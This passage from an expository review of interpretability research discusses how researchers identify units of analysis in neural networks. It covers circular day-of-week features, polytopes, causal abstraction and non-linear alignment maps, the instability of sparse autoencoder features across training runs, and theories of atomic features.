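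Splitting a concept across several units makes the list of units longer, but each unit can still be easy to interpret. Separate units for cold, mild and hot days, for example, could each have a clear label. Bricken and colleagues found many units that respond to one particular token in one kind of text. They suggested that these units gave the network finer control over the next token than separate units for the token and the context would. In deeper networks, later layers can change a unit's effect before it reaches the output, so this argument strictly applies only to units that feed the output directly.

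### Circles in language models

If we plot z₁ against z₂ as the temperature rises, we get a bent line. The natural unit may be the whole line rather than either axis. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) looked for units of this kind in real language models.

They first had to rule out collections of ordinary features that happen to share a plane. They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude might be for the places a text mentions, or shows it to be a mixture of parts that never occur together, such as a separate direction for each breed of dog. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible.

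Real data rarely fit these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close each candidate came. The first score measures how much one coordinate still depends on the other after the axes are rotated to make them as independent as possible. The second is the largest share of the points that fits within a narrow straight band. On a circle, knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values, and every narrow band misses most of the points.

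To find candidates, they grouped SAE directions that point in similar ways, because an SAE tends to divide a circle into short stretches and learn a separate but similar direction for each. An analyst who inspected these directions one at a time might find a clean unit for Monday and another for Tuesday without noticing the circle.

Engels and colleagues grouped the SAE directions for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, into 1,000 clusters. Three clusters formed circles representing the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century. Multiplying the two scores ranked these clusters 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively. Another way of combining the scores moved the months to 105th, so the ranking is only a rough guide. Engels and colleagues found few other shapes they could interpret, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

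A circle suits arithmetic that wraps around. Moving forward two days is a turn of about 103 degrees, whether the starting day is Monday or Saturday. Engels and colleagues asked models questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 similar questions about months, Mistral answered 125 correctly and Llama answered 143. GPT-2 answered 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions correctly, which is close to guessing, even though it also represents days and months on circles.

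To test whether the two better models use the circle, the researchers moved the activation to another day's position on it and set everything else in the layer to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation with one from a question about the other day. They also moved the activation within the plane they had found with the SAE in layer 8 of Mistral. The model then favoured the new answer by 2.01 logits on average, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted to labelled examples. When they reused both in layer 6, the model still favoured the new answer by 2.32 logits with the SAE plane, but the fitted circle had no effect. This is good evidence that the plane is part of how Mistral represents days.

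### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

If the circle is one unit, points between two days should also mean something. Engels and colleagues found some support for this. In Mistral, the activation for Monday moved slightly towards Sunday after the words "very early on" and towards Tuesday after "very late on".

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the prediction more thoroughly, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They drew a smooth curve through the activations for the seven days of the week and moved a layer 2 activation around it at constant speed. The model's behaviour barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Small disturbances to the activation also had the least effect near the seven days, including at points well inside or outside the curve.

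A replication found the same shifts for early and late times on the circle of weekdays, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" caused shifts of a similar size. When the model was completing sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. A change of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane moved the prediction by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but not on the circle.

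When a sentence said that a flight usually left on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday, the activation moved from Monday's position towards the centre of the circle, not round towards Tuesday, so the space between days on the circle doesn't represent uncertainty either. In almost 50,000 extracts from web pages, activations for the same day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from context that shifted all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted that shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters.

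The circle for days of the week has seven stable positions, so it is better described as seven states arranged in a ring than as a continuous quantity. Reading points on the circle as times of the week fails in the gaps between days, although ordinary text rarely seems to reach them. Days are discrete, so a continuous concept like colour might give a different result. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't fully understand why some regions of activation space resist disturbance, which weakens the evidence from the seven stable positions.

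The shape also doesn't show how the model does the arithmetic. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Feucht and others showing that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle for the calculation. This finding is compatible with the experiments on Mistral and Llama if the circle encodes the question's starting day for later layers and the addition happens elsewhere.

### When a direction changes meaning with strength

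Even when a concept has its own direction, that direction may keep the same meaning only over a certain range of activation. If every layer multiplied its input by fixed weights, doubling a layer's activation would double its effect on later layers without otherwise changing it. With ReLUs, a larger activation can also affect neurons that a smaller one does not. For example, a unit with activation z might feed two later neurons, one computing ReLU(z) and the other ReLU(z − 3). When z is between 0 and 3, the unit activates only the first neuron. Above 3 it activates both, so its effect changes if the second neuron contributes to a different concept.

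Black, Sharkey and colleagues proposed that regions of activation space are better units than directions. Each ReLU neuron divides the space in two, with the neuron on in one part and off in the other. Together, the neurons cut the space into many flat-sided regions called polytopes. Within a polytope, no neuron switches on or off, so the rest of the network acts as a linear function plus a constant. A direction therefore has a fixed effect inside one polytope but may have a different effect in the next.

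Black and colleagues conclude that a direction needs a "distribution of validity", a range of activations over which it represents its feature. The usual account of features as directions, they argue, doesn't specify this range. When they scaled up a layer's activations for a picture of a cougar, an image classifier called it a cheetah. A cheetah is also a big cat, so the scaling had changed only part of the meaning. This result is another reason to be cautious about the steering experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet.

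The polytope view is exact for networks whose neurons are all ReLUs, but there are far too many polytopes to label. A layer of 300 neurons with at least 300 inputs can divide its input space into 2³⁰⁰ polytopes, or about 10⁹⁰. Black and colleagues suggest grouping polytopes instead. Neighbouring polytopes differ only in whether one neuron is on or off, so they usually transform their inputs in similar ways. In GPT-2 and InceptionV1, most clusters of nearby activations had a single meaning, such as strings of DNA or a type of animal.

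Their results also supported using ordinary directions as units. They extracted 64 directions from a layer of GPT-2, using the same kind of factorisation as Colin and colleagues, and the directions seemed largely monosemantic. If meaning depended heavily on polytopes, even the best directions should have changed meaning as they crossed polytope boundaries. At normal strengths, crossing a boundary may therefore often make little difference.

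### Units defined by what they do

Planes, curves and groups of polytopes are richer units than directions. Causal abstraction is a general theory that covers most of them. Under this theory, an analyst writes down a simple algorithm with named variables and asks whether parts of the network play the same causal roles as those variables.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a puzzle used to study abstract thought in children and animals. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm first checks whether the objects in each pair match and then compares the two results.

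To test whether a network works this way, researchers run it on two inputs. Suppose both pairs match in the first input, but the left pair doesn't match in the second. If we run the algorithm on the first input but use the left pair's result from the second, the answer changes from "yes" to "no". The researchers make the corresponding replacement inside the network and check whether its answer changes too. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

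It is hard to know which part of the network to replace. Researchers choose a reversible function φ, called an alignment map, that converts the activation h into a new list of numbers, φ(h). They swap the numbers that are supposed to represent the variable, convert the list back into an activation, and run the rest of the network. The units are neurons if φ leaves h unchanged, directions or planes if it rotates the axes, and can be arbitrarily curved if φ can be any reversible function. Geiger and colleagues report that in the puzzle, groups of neurons did not match the algorithm's variables, but rotating the axes was enough to find units that did.

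### Maps that can fit anything

Allowing more complicated maps should fix some breakdowns, since a curved unit can follow a concept where a direction fails. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it perfectly. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
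- No two inputs produce the same activation in any layer.
- Every possible output results from some activation in each layer.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem is less surprising if we think of the map as a lookup table. Since each input has its own activation, the map can identify the input from h, calculate the value of the algorithm's variable, and put it in one of the new numbers. After a swap, it can look up the output that the algorithm would give and choose an activation that makes the network produce it. The map itself computes the algorithm, whether or not the network uses anything like it.

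Experiments show that this can happen in practice, even when the last assumption fails. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order in which the names appeared. With a small neural network as the map, they reached 100 per cent accuracy on models whose weights were still random. These models could not do the task, so the map matched them to an algorithm they didn't have.

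Maps restricted to rotations gave more sensible results. In the largest model tested, their accuracy rose as the model learned the task and was nearly perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively favourable to linear units, but say they can't justify the intuition formally. The dilemma in their title is that an analyst who uses only linear maps may miss anything the network represents in another way, but the test rules nothing out if the maps are unrestricted. According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody had yet found a variable in a pretrained large language model that has a causal role and needs a nonlinear map. Circular representations aren't counterexamples, because a rotation can find the plane they lie in.

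The same reasoning restricts the impossibility claim. If every input produces a different activation, any concept is some function of h, so an analyst who can use any function as a unit can match every label with err(x) = 0 on every input, even in an untrained network. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly give every input its own activation, if we ignore rounding. The three features that cancel out in a plane break this assumption, but real texts may never produce such exact cancellations. The claim that every choice of units fails is thus false for these layers unless it limits how complicated a unit can be.

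### What makes a richer unit worth having

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but don't think it makes causal abstraction useless. They compare the theorem to an argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, if any mapping is allowed, almost any physical object runs almost any program. In their view, a network may implement an algorithm in this minimal sense even if the algorithm doesn't explain the network well. A good explanation should also predict what happens on inputs not used to find the mapping. A child who has really learned to compare two pairs of shapes and faces should be able to do the same with arrows.

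Sutter and colleagues' results support this standard. A map they trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with another set. But the map did work on new sentences with familiar names, so an analyst who tested it only on those would have been misled.

Even a simple map can produce a unit that isn't real. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a linear map can join two unrelated directions into one apparent feature. Suppose one direction, g, records the gender of a sentence's subject (−1 for "man" and 1 for "woman"), and later layers ignore it. Another direction, n, controls the verb, which is singular if n is negative and plural if n is positive. For both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", n = −0.5, so the verb is "is".

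Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees and, ignoring scale, use the coordinates

u = g + n

v = g − n

The man's sentence has u = −1.5 and v = −0.5, and the woman's has u = 0.5. If we put the woman's u into the man's sentence and convert back, we get n = (u − v)/2 = 0.5, so the verb becomes "are". The opposite swap leaves the verb singular. Both results fit the false theory that the network uses plural verbs for women, but the network never connects gender to number. The swap itself turned the difference in gender into a change in n, which controls the verb.

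Sutter and colleagues found this false feature in Pythia-1b. A more worrying case involves a feature that researchers had considered plausible. People carry a one when they add 27 and 64, and researchers proposed in a benchmark that Llama-3.1-8B has a variable for this. Rotations had failed to find it. A slightly richer linear map appeared to succeed, but removing the two-dimensional plane it found reduced the model's accuracy on such sums only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random planes left it at 99.1. Other parts of the model may have compensated, so this doesn't completely rule out that the model uses the plane, but it is strong evidence that Llama doesn't use it to carry the one.

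A plot of the plane gave further evidence. One diagonal separated sums that carry from sums that don't, but moving along the other diagonal changed the answer. For a genuine feature, such as whether the subject of an ordinary sentence is singular or plural, the same direction separated the cases and changed the output. Analysts can run these checks on any linear unit, but they have to know what to look for, and a unit that passes could still fail on inputs unlike those they tested.

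## Whether a network has one set of units to find

A unit can look convincing even if it comes from the search method rather than the network. Repeating the search is one way to check, because independent searches should agree if the network has a single correct set of units. SAE training starts from random weights, so researchers can train several SAEs from different starting weights and compare the units they learn.

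### Same data, different units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 units each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose then used an algorithm to pair the units of one SAE with those of the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. They counted a pair as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by dictionary directions both produced it, and both cosines were at least 0.7.

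A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. This is a lenient threshold, because random directions in a space this large are nearly always close to perpendicular. Even so, the two SAEs shared only 42 per cent of their units. Two SAEs with 131,000 units each, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the units in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

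Some of the unshared units were easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test where the average was 0.72. Its closest counterpart in the other SAE responds to characters inside longer, often non-English words. Someone who had trained only that SAE would have had no evidence that the first unit could exist. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations, not a list of the features a model truly uses.

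Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 GPT-2 SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. On average, a unit reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. About 52 per cent of units were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for Pythia, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only dictionary directions and used smaller dictionaries and a different model.

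The unstable units mattered less to the network. Because they fired less often than stable ones, the researchers removed four times as many of them, but this still harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing stable units did. Unstable units also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable units.

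Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE made a bigger difference. A standard ReLU SAE had 81 per cent stable units and almost no unstable ones, but it explained only 83 per cent of the variance. The main design explained 89 per cent with about as many active units, which it fixes at 64.

The unstable units in different runs also covered nearly the same part of activation space. Suppose a network stores information in a plane. One SAE might cover the plane with three directions 120 degrees apart, and another with the same three directions turned by 60 degrees. Every unit is then 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart (a cosine similarity of ½), so no units match even though both SAEs cover the same plane.

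Gerasimov and colleagues produced a similar effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features unrestricted directions and put another 20 in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In cases like this, the whole plane is a better candidate for the unit than any single direction in it, as with the circle for days of the week. The experiment doesn't show that all unstable units in language models arise this way.

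Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same units. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four types of SAE on three language models, using between 5 million and 500 million tokens, and compared the smaller runs with the largest using Paulo and Belrose's matching rule. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction with 5 million tokens was fairly close to reconstruction with 500 million, but the two dictionaries shared only 2.2 per cent of their units. With 50 million tokens, the share rose to 28.9 per cent. For a ReLU SAE, it rose from 28.4 to 47.3 per cent with the same increase in tokens.

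These figures may overstate how much fully independent runs agree. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the two features have the same position in their respective dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely unless the runs had started from the same weights.

### What changes when a dictionary grows

The choice of dictionary size also affects which units an analyst finds. Bricken and colleagues saw a unit for base64, a way of writing data as text, split in a larger dictionary into three units for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. If splitting were the only change, a large dictionary would be a finer version of a small one.

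Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a network has one set of units to find, using GPT-2 and dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be divided further). To test completeness, they added units from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Adding a unit improves the reconstruction if it contributes new information, but worsens it if it repeats information already in the smaller dictionary, because the sum then counts that information twice.

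In a dictionary of 1,536 units, 657 had no close match in a smaller dictionary of 768. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". Adding such units to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction, so it had been missing some information altogether, as well as describing other things more coarsely.

Other units in the larger dictionaries resembled several smaller-dictionary units at once, like a unit for blue squares that combines "blue" and "square". To see whether such units could be divided, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. It rebuilt 49,152 directions from 2,304 new ones, using about four for each. The unit for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a unit's parts, a language model picked the right unit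 out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

This is good evidence that the units have meaningful parts, but not that they consist entirely of those parts. The second SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, and the rest could include whatever is specific to Einstein. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task.

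### When several explanations fit

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested a very large number of locations without correcting for those that would appear to respond by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether a film review was positive from the activations of a language model with random weights. Corrections for multiple tests and comparisons with random networks can catch many cases where such a result is mistaken for something the model learned. But they don't help when several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, and the paper argues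 that it is the deeper cause of misleading results in interpretability.

The paper distinguishes two sources of non-identifiability. Methods that only read activations, such as SAEs, face underspecification, because many dictionaries can describe the same activations about equally well. Methods that change activations face overdetermination, because a network may contain several mechanisms that can each produce the same behaviour. For example, if two parts of a network can each supply an answer, removing only one doesn't change the output, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Underspecification calls for stricter rules about what counts as an explanation, and overdetermination calls for more targeted experiments.

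This would explain why small choices, such as the random seed or the dictionary size, change the units so much. These choices also determine what an explanation predicts about new inputs, though nobody has tested whether they are the right choices for that purpose. But the paper acknowledges that identifiability is only an analogy here, because researchers haven't yet stated interpretability as a precise statistical problem, and it proposes a framework for doing so.

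Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, show that non-identifiability can remain even when every run finds the same dictionary. Take four directions of length one:

a = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

b = (0.6, −0.8, 0)

c = (0.6, 0, 0.8)

d = (0.6, 0, −0.8)

Both a + b and c + d equal (1.2, 0, 0). Given that activation, one encoder could mark a and b as active and another could mark c and d. Both descriptions are exact and use two units, so we can't choose between them by accuracy or sparsity. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, every encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different units on some inputs.

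They also give conditions under which both the dictionary and the activations are nearly unique. The directions that real inputs activate must be close enough to perpendicular to prevent coincidences like the one above, and units must occur in varied combinations. An analyst can check whether a trained SAE meets the first condition, because it concerns only the combinations that the data produce.

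However, disagreement between SAEs isn't enough to show that a network has no single set of units, because an SAE can fail to find a set that exists. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations in 768 dimensions from a known dictionary, with about 60 features active at a time. When the dictionary had 3,072 features, one common type of SAE recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.98. With 12,288 features, the average fell to 0.18.

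Choi and colleagues attribute part of this disagreement to the encoder, which estimates every unit's activation in a single step. They replaced the encoder with a search for the best sparse combination of units for each input, and recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings. On real image and language models, where nobody knows the true features, the same change made dictionaries 17.6 per cent more consistent between runs than the average of six SAE designs. The activations of matched units became 35.9 per cent more consistent. At least some of the disagreement therefore comes from the method used to find the units.

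### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that language models may have a single set of basic features after all. Their theory starts from one postulate, an exact form of the linear representation hypothesis. It states that there is a fixed list of M directions, called atoms, such that on every input x the activation is

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

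where none of the z's is negative and at most K of them are non-zero. K is the description length, the largest number of atoms needed for any input. The postulate also requires that a weighted sum of up to 2K atoms is never much shorter than the list of its weights. Two descriptions with K atoms each can differ in at most 2K places, so this condition ensures that different descriptions never produce the same activation. It rules out the coincidence a + b = c + d.

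Peng and colleagues prove from this postulate that no other dictionary that meets the same conditions can represent every activation exactly with a shorter description length. A competing dictionary with fewer directions must use at least 2K of them on some inputs. A computer has checked the proofs in Lean, a language for formal mathematics.

The case K = 1 shows why the description length has to double. Every activation is then a multiple of one atom, so the activations lie along M separate rays. A dictionary with fewer than M directions has no direction for at least one of those rays, and needs two or more directions to describe the activations along it. For larger K, the proof links each atom to the directions the rival dictionary needs to write it. If the rival dictionary used fewer than 2K directions on every input, each atom could be matched to a different rival direction, so the rival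 dictionary would need at least M directions.

The theorem also assumes that every combination of K features occurs, at varied strengths. The drawing network's animal dictionary could be sparser than its attributes only because the data lacked some combinations of attributes. Real features don't strictly meet this assumption either, since some can't occur together.

If the postulate is true of a layer, each atom has an exact reading on every input. An analyst finds this reading by finding the only combination of at most K atoms that adds up to the activation. Unlike a lookup table, this is a single rule for all inputs, although it may take more computation than a linear readout. The impossibility claim would then be false for that layer if people could also understand what each atom stands for, which the postulate doesn't guarantee.

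### Which atoms a small dictionary finds

Since M is probably enormous, any dictionary that researchers can train will be too small to hold every atom. Such a dictionary might consist of mixtures invented to save space. Peng and colleagues prove that it will instead contain the most common atoms, which they call the recovery principle. A dictionary of m units recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs on which atom i is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms except the m most common, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. The dictionary must allow K active units and come within a constant factor of the lowest possible reconstruction error. For every pair of atoms, each must sometimes occur without the other.

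Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day. This person could save space by inventing one word for the pair, but that word wouldn't help describe a tree in a field. Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are more useful if the two sometimes occur apart.

The theorem's guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, so that the tenth most common atom is a hundredth as common as the first, a dictionary of 10,000 units is guaranteed to recover only about 100 atoms, ignoring constants. If frequency is inversely proportional to rank, as it roughly is for words, the guarantee covers almost no atoms. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

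Researchers can still test some predictions of the recovery principle without knowing the atoms. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 units on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Embedding models turn a whole text into one list of numbers, which search engines, for example, can use to compare texts.

If small dictionaries contain the most common atoms, larger ones should contain them too. In the 4,096-unit dictionaries, 72.6 per cent of the directions for the Gemini model and 69.4 per cent for the other model had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger dictionaries. When Peng and colleagues compared the units' activations instead, the figures were 59.7 and 66.4 per cent.

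SAEs trained on different text should also share the atoms that are common in both training sets. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 units on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Pairs of dictionaries shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds perpendicular directions of greatest variation, the figure was at most 15 per cent and usually close to zero.

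The theory's most surprising prediction is that a broad unit that disappears as a dictionary grows should return when the dictionary grows further. In the smallest Gemini dictionary, one unit fired on 96 per cent of the test words starting with "ab" and on most of those starting with "ah", "ap" and "as". In a dictionary of 2,048 units, the broad "a" unit fired on only 24 per cent of the "ab" words, and a separate "ab" unit fired on 87 per cent. The dictionary of 131,072 units again had a broad unit, which fired on 95 per cent of the "ab" words, as well as a separate "ab" unit. In tests covering prefixes, places and species, units matched both broad and narrow categories best in the two largest dictionaries.

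Peng and colleagues explain this by comparing learned directions to molecules made of atoms. Suppose a model has atoms for "pet", "dog" and "cat". A dictionary with only one unit does best with a mixture that fires on all pets. With two units, it does best with "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so neither unit fires on all pets. With three, it can have a unit for each atom.

The same idea would explain some polysemantic units. One unit in the 4,096-unit Gemini dictionary responded to the word "transform", to electrical transformers and to the Transformers films. In the largest dictionary, separate units responded to each of these.

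### How strong is the evidence for atoms?

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that SAE units are arbitrary, but atoms are not the only possible explanation. A dictionary that described common topics in the data, instead of variables the model uses, would also keep many of its units as it grew and share them across collections of text. Principal component analysis is an easy baseline to beat, because its directions must be perpendicular and change a lot with the data. Peng and colleagues also didn't test whether changing a unit has the effect its meaning suggests.

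The return of broad units may have more to do with sparsity than with dictionary size. The smallest dictionaries allowed 32 active units on each input and the largest allowed 128. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 in the smaller dictionaries too, the broad "a" unit no longer disappeared. This fits the evidence that tight sparsity encourages absorption, and suggests an analyst may be able to keep broad units without training a very large dictionary.

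The tests also cover only two embedding models. Most interpretability research concerns the inner layers of models that generate text, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next.

Even in this theory, related features aren't completely unique. If "poodle" is never active without "dog", then for any positive number λ

z_dog a_dog + z_poodle a_poodle = (z_dog + λz_poodle) a_dog + z_poodle (a_poodle − λa_dog)

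Both sides describe the same activation and use the same number of units. The "poodle" direction on the right leaves out some of what poodles share with other dogs, so the "dog" unit fires more strongly on poodles. Each unit is active on the same inputs in both descriptions, but its direction or strength differs. For a version of their theory that allows such pairs, Peng and colleagues therefore prove only that a large enough dictionary recovers when each feature is active.

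The theory is also consistent with the disagreement between random seeds. If it is right, common atoms should appear in every run, while rare ones may be left out of some because the dictionary has limited space. Gerasimov and colleagues did find that unstable units fired less often than stable ones. But a theory consistent with so much disagreement is hard to refute with evidence about seeds alone. A stronger test would be to use the units' frequency and the dictionary's size to predict which units will reappear.

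### When training should produce single-meaning neurons

Peng and colleagues assume that a network has atoms. *Complete or Sparse* instead examines when training would produce a representation that lets an analyst recover the variables behind the data. In its model, a reversible function maps n hidden variables, such as an object's size and colour, to the input. A network with a layer of m neurons then learns to predict a label.

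The labels may depend on fewer than n quantities. For example, if they depend only on the sum of two variables, the network needs only one number. Let n′ be the number of independent weighted sums that the labels depend on. The paper proves four theorems about networks that have reached the lowest possible loss.

If m is at least n′, the part of the layer that affects the output is a linear function of the hidden variables, even if the variables produced the input in a complicated, nonlinear way. Each neuron may still respond to a mixture of variables.

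If m is less than n′, the best code is generally nonlinear, because no set of m weighted sums can preserve everything the labels depend on. The paper tested this with n′ = 8 and layers of 2 to 10 neurons. With fewer than 8 neurons, a nonlinear encoder predicted the labels better than a linear one, and with 8 or more, both were nearly perfect.

A third theorem gives conditions under which each neuron represents exactly one hidden variable. There must be as many neurons as hidden variables, and the labels must depend on every hidden variable. Activations can't be negative, and among equally accurate networks, training must favour the one with the smallest average squared activation. The theorem also assumes that the hidden variables are never negative and follow a particular distribution for each label.

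A simple case shows why these conditions discourage mixing. Suppose two independent variables, z₁ and z₂, follow exponential distributions with a mean of 1. A neuron that represents z₁ alone has a variance of 1 and an average squared activation of 2. A neuron that computes (z₁ + z₂)/√2 has the same variance but a higher mean, √2, so its average squared activation is 3. A neuron that computes (z₁ − z₂)/√2 would avoid this increase, but its activation would often be negative.

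In simulations, networks that met the conditions gradually developed one neuron for each hidden variable, while those that allowed negative activations kept mixing the variables. Moderate departures from most of the other assumptions only slightly weakened the match between neurons and variables, but allowing the variables themselves to be negative made it much worse.

The fourth theorem covers layers with fewer neurons than variables. It applies when the labels depend on the variables only through n′ weighted sums, the layer has at least n′ neurons, and at most k variables are active at once. If no two sets of k active variables give the same weighted sums, the trained layer also keeps them distinct. The variables then have a unique sparse description, which a sparse decoder can find given the right directions.

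Finding those directions is harder. When a dictionary-learning method was used to find them, the recovered variables had an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true ones if only one was active at a time, and a lower correlation if more were active. So even when a unique answer exists, the method may not find it exactly.

Together, the theorems suggest that superposition can stay linear when the output needs no more independent quantities than the layer has neurons. If the output needs more, the best code may be one that no dictionary of fixed directions describes exactly. Nobody knows n′ for ordinary language, so it is unclear which case applies to large language models. The theorems also assume that the data come from a true set of hidden variables and that training finds the best possible network.

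### Unique, stable and understandable

Much of the disagreement about whether networks have true features comes from treating uniqueness, stability and understandability as the same property. A set of units is unique if it is the only one allowed by the activations and the rules for what counts as a good description. It is stable if a method finds nearly the same units every time. It is understandable if a person can say what each unit stands for.

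Neurons are stable, since everyone who examines the same network finds the same ones, but many of them aren't understandable. Learned dictionaries can also be stable just because their training started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose report that this is true of every sparse autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they found something in the model.

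A unit can be understandable but unstable, like the one for country names in Supreme Court citations. Gerasimov and colleagues found an extreme case when they trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Automated tests still gave many of the units high interpretability scores, but hardly any reappeared from one run to the next. Comparing runs can therefore reveal a failure that doesn't show up in the scores.

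A particular method can also fail to find a set of units even when that set is unique, as happened with the artificial data of Choi and colleagues. A unique set may not be understandable either, since a unit could be like a program's loop counter. Peng and colleagues hypothesize that people and models may arrive at similar concepts because both need sparse descriptions.

There is some evidence that understandable units also tend to be shared by different networks. *Complete or Sparse* compared neurons across four image models. In all twelve comparisons, neurons with higher interpretability scores tended to have closer counterparts in the other model. The relationship was weaker in language models, and in brain recordings from two macaques it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

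The impossibility claim concerns only whether people can understand the units on every input. A set of units that kept its meaning everywhere would refute the claim, even if other sets were just as good and no method found the same one twice. Uniqueness matters more if some units can't be understood. An analyst can look for another dictionary if many are equally good. But if a network has only one efficient dictionary, replacing the units that nobody understands means accepting a larger dictionary, longer descriptions or some error.

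## Whether interpretations hold on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers find and label units on one collection of inputs, then rely on those labels for other inputs. A difference between the two collections, called a distribution shift, can make an interpretation fail in two ways. The network's representation may degrade, so that its activations no longer encode the concept. Or the activations may still encode the concept, while the analyst's unit no longer tracks it accurately.

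Suppose a unit labelled "French text" doesn't activate on a French sentence full of spelling mistakes. If the layer no longer encodes that the text is French, no choice of units there could detect it, and the network will probably reply as though it hadn't recognised the language. If the network replies in fluent French, the layer probably carried the information in a form that this unit didn't detect but a better one could have.

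### New combinations of familiar concepts

These failures are easiest to separate in artificial data, where the researcher chooses the true features. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) sampled lists of feature strengths between 0 and 1, with only a few features active at once, and converted each list into an activation with fewer dimensions than features. They kept certain combinations of active features out of the training data. With three features, for example, the training data might pair feature 1 with 2 and feature 2 with 3, but never 1 with 3.

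The three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, show how a readout can be exact on the training data and wrong elsewhere. A readout perpendicular to w₂, suitably scaled, gives f₁ − f₃. Features 1 and 3 never occur together in the training data, so applying a ReLU to this readout gives exactly f₁ there. On the held-out pair, when both features are at full strength, it gives 0. Tests on data like the training data could not reveal this error.

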